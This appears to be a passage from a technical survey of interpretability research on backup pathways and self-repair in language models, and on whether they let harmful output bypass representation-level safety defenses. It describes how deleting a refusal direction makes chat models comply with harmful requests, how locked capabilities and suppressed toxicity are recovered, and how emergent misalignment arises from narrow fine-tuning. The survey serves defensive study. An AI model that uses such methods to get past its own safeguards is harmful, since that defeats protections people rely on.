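The output here means the logits of all possible next tokens, not only those of the two names. The score gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability, and it is unaffected by any shift that raises or lowers all logits equally. The procedure needs no labels because the score doesn't depend on the right answer. Scoring all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes on one GPU.

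A toy network that outputs max(p, b), with p = 3 and b = 2, shows what the procedure can and can't find. A third part, n, also has the value 2 but doesn't affect the output.

| Part | Effect of removing it while p is present | Effect once p is gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, when the output is max(p, b) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, when the output is p + b | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is a parallel route, but it gets the same score as the irrelevant part because the subtraction removes whatever importance a head already had. Only heads that become more important rank highly. A developer who wants to find everything that could carry a behavior should look at the third column as well as the growth.

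The first two rows illustrate Gong and colleagues' Proposition 1, which states that measuring single components in the intact model isn't always enough to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The proof uses the formula q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is gone. When q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero. If q and b can only be 0 or 1, the formula equals max(q, b).

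The proof needs only one prompt, which limits how well it applies to real models. On a different prompt, p might be 1 while b is still 2. Then b supplies the output, and an ordinary ablation would expose it. A backup can stay hidden only while the primary component dominates on every tested prompt, so testing more varied prompts might reveal the backup without ablating any other component.

Removing the whole primary set at once can also reveal backups that pairwise tests miss. Suppose the output is max(p₁, p₂, b), with values 3, 3 and 2. Removing b together with either primary still leaves 3, so no pair that includes b shows an effect. Removing both primaries lowers the output to 2, and then removing b lowers it to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that their comparison captures interactions of every order between a head and the primary set, without separate tests of each combination.

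### What takes over from the name movers

Ablating the three name movers lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 logits to 2.29. The direct effects behind that small change moved much more:

| Heads | Direct effect on the lead, intact | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

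After the removal, the backups roughly tripled their contribution, but this replaced less than half of what the model lost. The other 133 heads replaced slightly more than the backups did. Together, those heads had been lowering the right name's lead, and after the removal they raised it a little. L10H7, which opposes the name movers in the intact model, was one of the heads that changed. Gong and colleagues repeatedly found it among the eight heads whose direct effects changed most. L11H10 also opposes the name movers, so it may have contributed to the change. If these two heads explain most of the change, their reduced opposition replaced about as much of the loss as the backups did, even in the standard example of a backup circuit.

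The eight backups, as a group, already contributed +0.57 before the name movers were removed, so they are partly a parallel route, and only the increase in their contribution counts as self-repair. To check that the increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond. The lead fell by another 0.57.

The eleven heads are the main heads and every backup documented in years of work on this circuit. Removing them all together lowers the lead by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects (0.67), as expected if the heads are redundant. But a lead of about 1.27 remains, half the original, and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right.

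### How well the procedure finds them

Gong and colleagues graded the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution score from the intact model. Despite this high AUC, only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads, and six are among the top twenty.

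The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage caused, shift in output and depth in the network. With these matched sets, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The final rescaling doesn't explain the result, because holding all the normalization statistics at their intact scale raised the AUC to 0.983.

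The test is partly circular. Researchers originally identified the backups by knocking out the name movers and seeing which heads responded, so a method that does the same has an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five quiet name-moving heads, using only attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983. The second list reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because three of its five heads were also on the original list.

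It also shows that the intact model contained more clues than 0.665 implies. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96. Neither result contradicts Proposition 1, which is about perfectly dormant backups, because these heads read the right name even in the intact model and write it weakly. However, using the first clue requires knowing the primary heads and using the second requires understanding the task, and nobody understands most harmful behavior in this much detail.

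### Weaker results elsewhere

Nobody has a list of documented backups for other circuits, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They removed a primary set of heads, held one other head at the output it had in the intact model, and recorded how much worse the model did because that head couldn't respond to the removal. They then compared these drops in performance with the conditional co-ablation ranking, using four primary sets and three kinds of prompt for each.

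The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was +0.123, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement. Even for the name movers it was only +0.204, and for the heads that detect repeated names it was +0.030. A method this weakly correlated with actual repair can suggest where to look, but it would miss many of the components that take over.

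Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model they removed the four heads that did this most clearly, plus ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads, but so did removing ten heads chosen by the best gradient-based score from the intact model. Averaged over model families, the gradient-based choice did slightly better, with 6.9 times the random damage against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. The large advantage that conditional co-ablation had in GPT-2-small did not carry over to these models. The test also can't distinguish dormant backups from parallel routes, since removing either would do extra damage.

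### Alternatives that circuit searches leave out

Conditional co-ablation starts from a known main circuit, but the automated tools that find such circuits can leave out an alternative. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, where they describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

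Most circuit-finding tools use noising, which means they run the model on a normal prompt, replace the activation on one connection with its value on an altered prompt, and check whether the answer changes. If inputs A₁ and A₂ feed an OR gate, replacing only A₁ changes nothing, because A₂ is enough. A search that discards connections one at a time will drop A₁ and then keep A₂, which has become necessary. Faster methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss both. The search also favors small circuits, which works against keeping the second path, so the resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behavior while omitting a working alternative.

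Denoising instead starts from the altered prompt and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either A₁ or A₂ brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. It misses AND gates because restoring one input isn't enough. Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. They assign a connection to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, to an AND gate if only noising does, and to an ADDER if both do. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

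Denoising is attractive for testing a defense because the tester doesn't have to identify a primary circuit first. But it restores activations from the intact run, so it has nothing to restore for a component that writes nothing in that run. In the additive version of max(p, b), the later component writes max(0, b − p), which is 0 while p is present, and copying that 0 into another run has no effect. Denoising should therefore be good at finding two active inputs when either is enough, but bad at finding a component that starts writing only after the main one is removed.

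### A search that found no replacement

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removed a circuit and found no strong compact replacement. They studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". They tested GPT-2-small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

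For each model, Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components with a gradient-based method and took the smallest set that recovered 85% of the difference between the two prompts. This set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. The top 20 connections were essential. Corrupting only these, by giving them their values from the opposite prompt, reduced the recovered share to between 1% and 6%. No other set of 20 that they tried brought it below 58%.

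One study looked for a backup circuit by removing the main one from the graph of connections and searching what was left. In every model, the best circuit from the new search recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. When only the top 20 connections were removed, the best circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

What this means depends on what "removed" means. If the old connections had kept working while the search merely ignored them, a dormant backup would have had no reason to respond, and finding none would be uninformative. The scoring rule suggests otherwise. Punzo and colleagues score a circuit by starting from the opposite prompt and restoring only the connections in that circuit. A removed connection can't be in the new circuit, so it keeps its corrupted value. In effect, the connections were ablated when the new circuits were scored. The numbers agree with this, since the best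 results without the top 20 connections are close to those from simply corrupting them:

| Model | Share recovered after corrupting the top 20 | Best share after removing them and searching again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the removed connections were also corrupted while the method ranked the remaining ones. If they weren't, the ranking could have overlooked a dormant backup. This concern is limited because the middle column doesn't depend on any ranking. Every other connection was available there, and the behavior still collapsed.

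The null result is real, but it supports only limited conclusions. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so cutting the path by which the verb enters the network would leave any later backup without the information that distinguishes them. Removing the full circuit is also a less informative test than removing 20 connections, because the full circuit may already contain the parallel routes.

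The kind of corruption also matters. A connection carrying its value from the opposite prompt still sends a strong signal, but for the wrong answer, so a backup that responds to a missing signal might not activate. Punzo and colleagues say their search doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that another objective or dataset would reveal.

### Pathways that the experiment itself switches on

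An experiment can also make a pathway look important when the model never uses it. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few directions, using its value from another prompt. If the answer changes as expected, those directions seem to carry the feature being studied. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that the patch can produce this change by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

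Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first varies with the name in the prompt, but later layers don't use it. They use the second, which is always 0. One prompt produces (0, 0) and another produces (2, 0). Replacing all of (0, 0) with (2, 0) doesn't change the output, because only the unused number changes. But patching only along the diagonal between the two numbers does change it. The part of (2, 0) that lies on the diagonal is (1, 1), so (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), and the second number is no longer 0. The diagonal appears to carry the name, although the model never passes the name along that way.

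Replacing the whole activation is a useful check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from the original experiments on the name-identification task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most researchers would want to keep. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy example is just arithmetic, so this kind of false result is clearly possible. The disagreement is about which results to count as false and how often they occur in well-run experiments.

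Either way, "dormant" here means that the second number in the example moves only because the patch moves it. It doesn't take over when something else fails, so finding such a pathway is no evidence of a backup. The pathway could still mislead someone building a defense that deletes one direction. Deleting the diagonal from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which again changes the second number. The edit would change the model's behavior without removing anything the behavior depended on.

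### Dormant backups or counterweights?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as heads that become active when the main ones fail. Ahmad and colleagues describe several of the same heads as counterweights, whose contributions rise proportionally as the main signal weakens. They tested this by changing the signal from heads L9H6 and L9H9 in steps, from the right name toward the wrong one.

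Four of the eight documented backup heads (L10H2, L10H10, L11H2 and L11H9) followed the straight line that the counterweight account predicts. L10H1 and L10H6 showed no measurable response. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as the altered heads, so the change couldn't reach them.

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the main name movers can't activate those last two heads, L9H0 and L9H7, either. Heads in the same layer don't read each other's outputs, and the remaining main name mover, L10H0, is a layer later, so L9H0 and L9H7 write the same thing whether or not the name movers are there. They can matter more after the removal only because something later in the model has changed, which makes them parallel routes rather than heads that switch on.

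Gong and colleagues have data that suit the counterweight account quite well. They reduced the output of the three name movers in steps and measured the average response of the eight backups:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Further loss in the lead from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
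| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise almost in a straight line from the first step. A group of heads that stayed inactive until the name movers were almost completely removed would produce a flat stretch and then a bend. But both measures are averages over heads and prompts, so they could look just as smooth if each head switched on abruptly at a different point on each prompt.

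L10H6 is harder for the counterweight account to explain. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect on the lead rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers are removed. Any part of that rise not due to rescaling must come from removing L9H6 and L9H9, since L10H0 is in the same layer as L10H6 and can't affect its input. But when Ahmad and colleagues varied those two heads, they measured a slope of only −0.012 (standard error 0.007).

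The results may differ because the studies disturbed the name movers in different ways. Ahmad and colleagues changed which name the two heads favored, so the heads still wrote a name, while Gong and colleagues set the heads' output to zero. A head that reduces its output whenever a name has already been written would respond to the deletion but not to the swap. The difference could also come from measurement, since one study measured total effects and the other direct effects. The choice of baseline may matter too, because Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten heads they could reach, including L10H6, show a coupling under a different baseline.

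An experiment could settle this by testing each backup separately, prompt by prompt, in two ways. The researcher would shrink the name movers' output toward zero in small steps and, in a separate test, shift it toward the wrong name in equally small steps without weakening it. Both tests should use the same measure of the backup's total effect and hold the normalization scale and L10H7 fixed, so that neither of these can cause the response.

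A counterweight should respond in proportion to even the first small change, while a dormant backup should respond only once the name movers are weak enough. If L10H6 did not respond to the shift toward the wrong name but took over when the output disappeared, that would be close to the result that Ahmad and colleagues say would refute their claim. It would also mean that slightly weakening a harmful representation and watching what responds is not a safe way to find out what would replace it.

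## Tests on refusal and harm representations with the weights held fixed

The damaged networks described so far were recalling facts, completing sentences with names, or judging whether statements were true. The argument that carries these results over to safety has four steps:

1. Networks often compensate when someone ablates a part of them.
2. Harmful output depends on parts of the same kind.
3. A representation-level defense disables some of those parts.
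4. Other parts may therefore carry the harmful output.

The conclusion is only that self-repair and redundant pathways may provide routes around representation-level safety defenses, which is hard to deny. How much this should worry a developer depends on how well the steps of the argument hold for real defenses.

Compensation is common but usually partial, and Punzo and colleagues removed a circuit for which they found no compact replacement. Harmful output plausibly depends on the same kinds of components, because a transformer uses attention heads and MLP layers for everything it writes. Harmful answers also consist largely of facts, which is what McGrath and colleagues tested. But their prompts called for a single token, and a harmful answer can run to hundreds. If compensation preserved each token with a probability of 99%, a 200-token answer would survive unchanged only about 13% of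 the time. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, since a few changed words rarely ruin an answer, but recovering a page of instructions is still much harder than recovering one token.

The weakest step, at least for rerouting, is the claim that a defense disables some parts and leaves the others as they were.

### Training can push down a backup that ablation leaves alone

An ablation study removes a part once, without adjusting the other weights. Rerouting recomputes its loss from the activations at every training step, so if a backup becomes active during training and starts to restore the old activation, the loss rises and the next steps weaken the backup too.

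The toy network that outputs max(p, b), with p = 3 and b = 2, shows the difference. Suppose training penalizes the output, and each step subtracts 1 from the larger of p and b, or from p if they are equal.

| Training step | p | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating p would leave an output of 2. Training reduces the output to 0 without anyone needing to know about b, because training starts to lower b as soon as p drops below b.

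In practice, rerouting gives a weaker guarantee. It suppresses only backups that restore the old activation, not those that produce the same text from an activation orthogonal to it. Training also can't detect or change a component that takes over in the 11 layers above the adapters. A backup that stays inactive on the training text gets no training signal to weaken it, even if it would activate on other text.

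Ablation studies therefore probably overstate the danger from backups that restore the old representation, and they do not establish how dangerous other backups are. A direct test would look for components that still produce harmful text in a model whose activations have been rerouted. The closest existing experiments are on refusal, withheld quiz answers and swearing.

### Refusal has little working redundancy

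Researchers have ablated refusal more than any other safety behavior, and with the weights fixed it usually collapses. Arditi and colleagues deleted one direction from the activations at every layer and every token. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer, so no backup mechanism restored the behavior. Newer reasoning models give similar results. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the same kind of deletion lowered GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on 487 harmful prompts from 93.4% to 3.5% or 7.0%, depending on which tokens the direction came from. The rates after deletion may be too high, because the scoring counted unfinished answers as refusals.

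Several components can produce refusal even when deleting a single direction disables it. Suppose three components each add 1 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Ablating any two of them leaves a total of 1, so the model still refuses. Deleting the direction removes all three contributions at once, so the spare components don't help. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that several features represent refusal, but call this redundancy "not functional" because deleting a single direction disables refusal.

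The same would apply to harmful output if the backup components that produce it wrote along the direction that a defense deletes. Nobody has shown that they do, and a harmful answer conveys much more information than a refusal.

Some models keep more of their refusal behavior than others after this kind of edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) names self-repair as a possible cause but does not measure it.

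### Dormant features behind refusal

Prakash and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, and report features that contribute to refusal only after other features are removed. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature is inactive when its weight is zero.

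Prakash and colleagues searched, for 861 harmful prompts, the features closest to the refusal direction for sets whose removal made the model comply. They discarded the features that made little difference, which left 110 for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Removing the selected features made Llama comply with about 70% of the prompts and Gemma with about 33%.

The researchers then checked whether these features were active on the prompts where they seemed to matter. In Llama, 77 of the 110 were silent, as were 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538. With all the features removed, Llama complied with about 600 prompts and Gemma with about 280. With only the active ones removed, those numbers fell to 372 and 103. So on about 200 prompts per model, the model kept refusing unless the silent features were also removed, as would be expected if they were a dormant backup.

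The researchers also monitored the inactive features while they removed the active ones. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features became active, about 97% of them on the start-of-text token. In this kind of model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the start-of-text token contains no information about the request. A feature that becomes active there is responding to the edit, and the same edit would activate it whatever the request. It could still affect refusal, because every later token can read from the start-of-text token. Gemma's features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the start-of-text token accounted for the largest share, 16%.

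Some of the apparent dormancy may come from the autoencoders, because both sets set a feature to zero when its underlying value is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the underlying value rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the reported value jumps from 0 to 1.1. The feature appears to have switched on, although the network has changed only slightly. A counterweight that responds linearly could therefore look like a dormant backup.

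One step in the analysis also suggests that the silent features weren't completely inactive. Prakash and colleagues removed only these features and kept the prompts on which this had an effect. Setting an activation to zero can't change anything if it is already zero, so the features must have been active somewhere on those prompts, perhaps on tokens that the first check didn't cover.

As a control, the researchers removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Llama then complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five, so the selected features matter to refusal. The control doesn't establish how many arbitrary silent features would become active after the same edit, so the 74% has no baseline. In another test, the researchers set the redundant features to high values during harmless requests. Gemma generated warnings that meditation was harmful and, at higher values, refusals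 to discuss it, while Llama sometimes repeated the word "no". This suggests that the features can promote refusal, although they may never reach such values without intervention. Prakash and colleagues caution that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

The study is reasonable evidence that refusal has some redundancy, and weaker evidence that the redundant features are dormant. It is consistent with the collapse Arditi and colleagues saw. Prakash and colleagues chose candidate features for their closeness to the refusal direction, so deleting that direction would weaken the active and dormant features together.

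All of these results concern refusal. Backup pathways for refusal are only weak evidence that a model has backup pathways for writing dangerous instructions. A refusal backup only has to signal that the model should decline, and almost any refusal will do, while a backup for a harmful answer has to supply the right content token after token.

### Training a model to rebuild refusal

Some defenses try to give refusal the redundancy it lacks by training the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) is an early example. After this training, a Llama-3-8B model without its refusal direction might begin as if to comply, but then decline or explain why the request was harmful. Some adversarial prompts still worked, often ones that put the model in a linguistic context very different from that of the harmless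 instructions used to calculate the direction.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, train the model to refuse even while they randomly delete the refusal direction. For each training example, each layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and each token in a selected layer has a 50% chance of losing the direction, so the deletion affects a quarter of all positions on average. The training also includes harmful answers that have already begun, so that the model learns to stop partway.

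With the refusal direction deleted, Llama-3-8B answered 92.5% of harmful prompts before the training and 0.2% after it. The training helped less on Llama-2-7B, where the rate fell from 90.4% to 36.9%.

Both figures come from deleting a direction that Xie and colleagues computed afresh on the trained model. When they deleted the original model's direction from the trained Llama-2, it answered none of the harmful prompts. The model had learned to refuse without the old direction, but on many prompts its refusal depended on a new one. Varying the probability of deletion on Llama-3-8B shows the same thing more clearly:

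| Probability of deletion in training | Harmful prompts answered after deleting the old direction | After deleting a newly computed direction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

When training deleted the refusal direction with a probability of 0.3, refusal mostly moved away from that direction, so a test of the old direction alone would have made refusal look robust. Higher probabilities fixed this, but the model refused more harmless prompts, up to half of them when training always deleted the direction.

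Coalson and Hong found a direction whose deletion disables refusal, deleted it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this for ten rounds, each time finding another such direction and training with all the directions found so far deleted. In the resulting Llama-3-8B model, deleting all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

They also trained a variant in which each round deleted only the latest direction, so the model could return to earlier ones. Deleting all ten directions in that model raised the rate to 97%, yet several of them could each trigger refusal alone when the researchers added them to harmless prompts. A component that can cause a behavior therefore may not be able to sustain it once the other causes are gone, and only a component that can sustain it is a backup.

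The 1% comes from the easiest version of the test, because the model had been trained to refuse without exactly those ten directions. A newly computed direction can do much more damage, as the Llama-2 result shows. The later directions are also hard to interpret, because the first five responded to harmful prompts but the last five hardly responded to anything. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had by then begun to encode refusal nonlinearly, which a search for directions misses.

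Across five models and six kinds of prompt-based attack, the method let through 1.6% of attempts on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for the other defenses tested. The difference between it and the best of these, latent adversarial training, was not statistically significant.

These methods use compensation to help the defender. They create a new route, so their success is not evidence that rerouted models contain backups for harmful output. It does suggest that networks have room for such backups if training creates them, and attempts to recover harmful output through further training test that possibility.

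### Harmful answers from rerouted models

Xie and colleagues also tested models defended by circuit breakers, which brings the evidence closer to harmful output. Normally, the defended Llama-3-8B answered 0.4% of harmful prompts, but it answered 48.0% after the researchers deleted the original chat model's refusal direction. Deleting a direction computed on the defended model itself raised the rate only to 1.2%. The pattern was reversed on Llama-2-7B, where deleting the original model's direction gave a rate of 7.9% and deleting the defended model's own direction gave 66.0%.

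These answers could have come from a second computation. Or the deletion could have altered the activations that the adapters had learned to recognize, so that rerouting never triggered and the original computation ran as usual. The activations at layers 10 and 20 could help show which happened.

### A capability locked behind rerouting

Le and colleagues used rerouting to hide a harmless capability, which let them check whether the capability was still there. They trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt included a password. They then applied rerouting to the locked models so that it acted when the password was missing.

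With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the ceiling set by the base model. Without it, none of the recovery methods tested, including fine-tuning, restored more than 19% of the accuracy lost to the lock. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the plain password lock.

The password result shows that rerouting gated the capability without erasing it. A password contains no science, so the knowledge behind the correct answers must still have been in the network. Removing the adapter provides weaker evidence. Training the adapter doesn't change the underlying weights, so removing it would restore the earlier model even if rerouting had completely blocked the capability.

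Neither result is evidence of a second route. When the prompt contains the password, the activations presumably aren't rerouted, and the original computation answers the question. When the adapter is gone, there is no rerouting to get around. Correct answers without the password, while the activations were still rerouted, would be evidence of a second route, but the experiments didn't produce any.

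The failed recoveries don't rule out a second route either. Most of the methods applied the same fixed change on every prompt. One edit matched the unlocked activations very closely along the direction that controls the lock, yet it recovered nothing, because rerouting disrupted the signal again in later layers. This explains why the edit failed to reopen the original computation but leaves open whether another computation could have answered the questions.

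The 19% limit also applies only to models that Le and colleagues built. On a similar model that other researchers released, one method seemed to recover 89% of the lost performance, judging by the logits of the possible answers. Much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. The edit was designed to restore the original signal, so this 35% is more likely to come from a partly reopened gate than from a backup.

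An ordinary circuit breaker might also preserve less of the ability it suppresses than this lock did. The locked models had to keep answering correctly whenever the password appeared, but a safety developer has no reason to preserve harmful answers under any condition.

### Toxicity that training bypassed

An older study shows the same difference between gating and erasing in more detail. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. This method targets the model's outputs, so it isn't a representation-level defense, but Lee and colleagues also examined how it changed the representations.

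Each neuron in an MLP layer has one set of weights that determines which activations make it fire and another, its value vector, that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's activations, then collected 128 value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the classifier's weights. Many of these vectors raised the logits of insults or obscenities.

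Preference training cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Instead, small changes across the layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly.

As a simplified example, suppose a neuron fires only when the first number in the residual stream is positive, and in proportion to that number. At (0.5, 2) it fires with strength 0.5. If training adds a shift of (−0.6, 0), the stream becomes (−0.1, 2) and the neuron doesn't fire. Its value vector is unchanged, and anything that cancels the shift will make it fire again. Lee and colleagues found a simple way to bring the toxic output back.

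The returning toxicity would come from the original neurons, so this is another case where the old computation survives and no backup is needed. The case does support the premise that harmful output depends on ordinary components. Subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer lowered the toxicity score only to 0.305, which suggests that other vectors were contributing in parallel. But swearing needs little more than a higher probability for certain words, and GPT-2 medium is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would assemble a long harmful answer.

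### The case for a few critical paths

In *TraceRouter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take roughly the view that harmful content always travels along a small number of paths, so a defender could find and cut them without worrying about backup paths. They agree that harmful content is spread across layers, and argue that defenses fail because they suppress isolated neurons and not the paths between them.

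TraceRouter first looks for the layer where harmful content emerges, then uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out a set of source neurons. It sets these to zero and measures how later neurons react. A later neuron's score is

score = how often it is active × its average strength when active × how much it changes when the sources are removed

The method treats the neurons with the highest scores as the harmful path and multiplies their activations by 1 − λ, where λ sets the strength of the intervention.

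Across five kinds of attack, TraceRouter blocked an average of 99.6% of attempts on Llama-3-8B and 98.8% on Mistral-7B, compared with 97.4% and 90.6% for circuit breakers. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. Suppressing selected neurons can therefore stop most of the harmful output those attacks would otherwise produce.

Shi and colleagues' results don't show that the neurons they suppressed were the only route for harmful content. Their full method did better than a version that suppressed only the source neurons, in both language and image models, and they take this as proof that a defense must cut the whole path. But if all the harmful content came from the source neurons, silencing them completely would have stopped it from reaching the later ones. Unless the simpler version only weakened the source neurons, the later neurons must have been getting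 some of the content from elsewhere, as one would expect if the source neurons had parallel routes or backups.

The effect of the intervention also depends on its strength, λ. With λ = 1, the selected neurons go to zero, which is an ordinary ablation. Shi and colleagues preferred λ = 2, which they chose on an image generator. It multiplies each activation by −1, so the neurons push in the opposite direction. Suppose the path contributes 3 to a harmful output and a parallel route contributes 2. Ablating the path leaves 2, whereas reversing it gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the harmful output disappears even though the parallel route is untouched. Success with a reversed path therefore doesn't show that ablating it would have been enough. The example may not describe the researchers' language-model results, because they tuned λ separately to balance safety and usefulness.

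TraceRouter's causal checks cover only image generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, amplifying the path lowered the share of safe outputs from 82.2% to 72.2%, and suppressing random paths of similar strength lowered it to 68.7%. The chosen neurons therefore matter in that model, and suppressing arbitrary paths doesn't produce the same benefit. Llama and Mistral didn't get the same checks, so it is less clear that TraceRouter found the paths that harmful text depends on in those models.

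The scoring rule would also miss a dormant backup. A neuron that is silent in the intact model has zero activity, so it scores zero however strongly it reacts to the removal. In the additive version of max(p, b), the backup goes from 0 to 2 when p is removed, but the formula multiplies that change by the backup's original activity of zero. Scoring neurons by their activity after the removal would fix this, much as conditional co-ablation measures each head again after the primary heads are removed.

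## Training experiments in which blocked behavior returns

Most of the experiments so far kept a model's weights fixed, so any component that compensated for a lost function must already have been in the network. With further training, gradient descent can also build a new route. When blocked behavior returns after training, the model may be using its old route again, a new one, or a part of the mechanism that the block never covered.

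These explanations can overlap. Suppose fine-tuning rewards an output of 1, and the output is a + 0.1w, with a and w both starting at 0. Gradient descent changes a much faster than w because a has ten times as much influence on the output. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, the output grows like this:

| | After 20 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
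| a and w both free | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a held at 0 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

When neither a nor w is blocked, a supplies 99% of the output, so a researcher looking for the output's source would find a and ignore w. Blocking a seems to work for the first 20 training steps, but after 3,000 steps the output has almost fully returned. The route through w is new, since w was 0 before training. The block was also incomplete from the start, because nothing kept w from growing.

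### How BLOCK-EM works

The most detailed study of blocked behavior returning is *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which examines emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain also misbehaves on unrelated prompts. For example, a model trained to give bad financial advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. *BLOCK-EM* tried to stop this spread while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

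They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), the share of misaligned answers to a separate set of general prompts had risen from 0% to 40%. To find out which internal features were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 20 and compared the original model with the misaligned one on 44 other prompts. The search had three steps:

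1. Find the features whose average activation rose or fell most during the fine-tuning.
2. Add each feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it. Keep the features that can make the original model misaligned when pushed one way and make the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.
3. Rank these features by how strongly they change behavior before more than 10% of the answers become incoherent.

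This left 20 features. The second step is meant to exclude features that change with misalignment but don't cause it. Penalizing random features, or features chosen by the first step alone, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

block loss = sum over features that rose of max(0, z − z₀)² + sum over features that fell of max(0, z₀ − z)²

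total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × block loss

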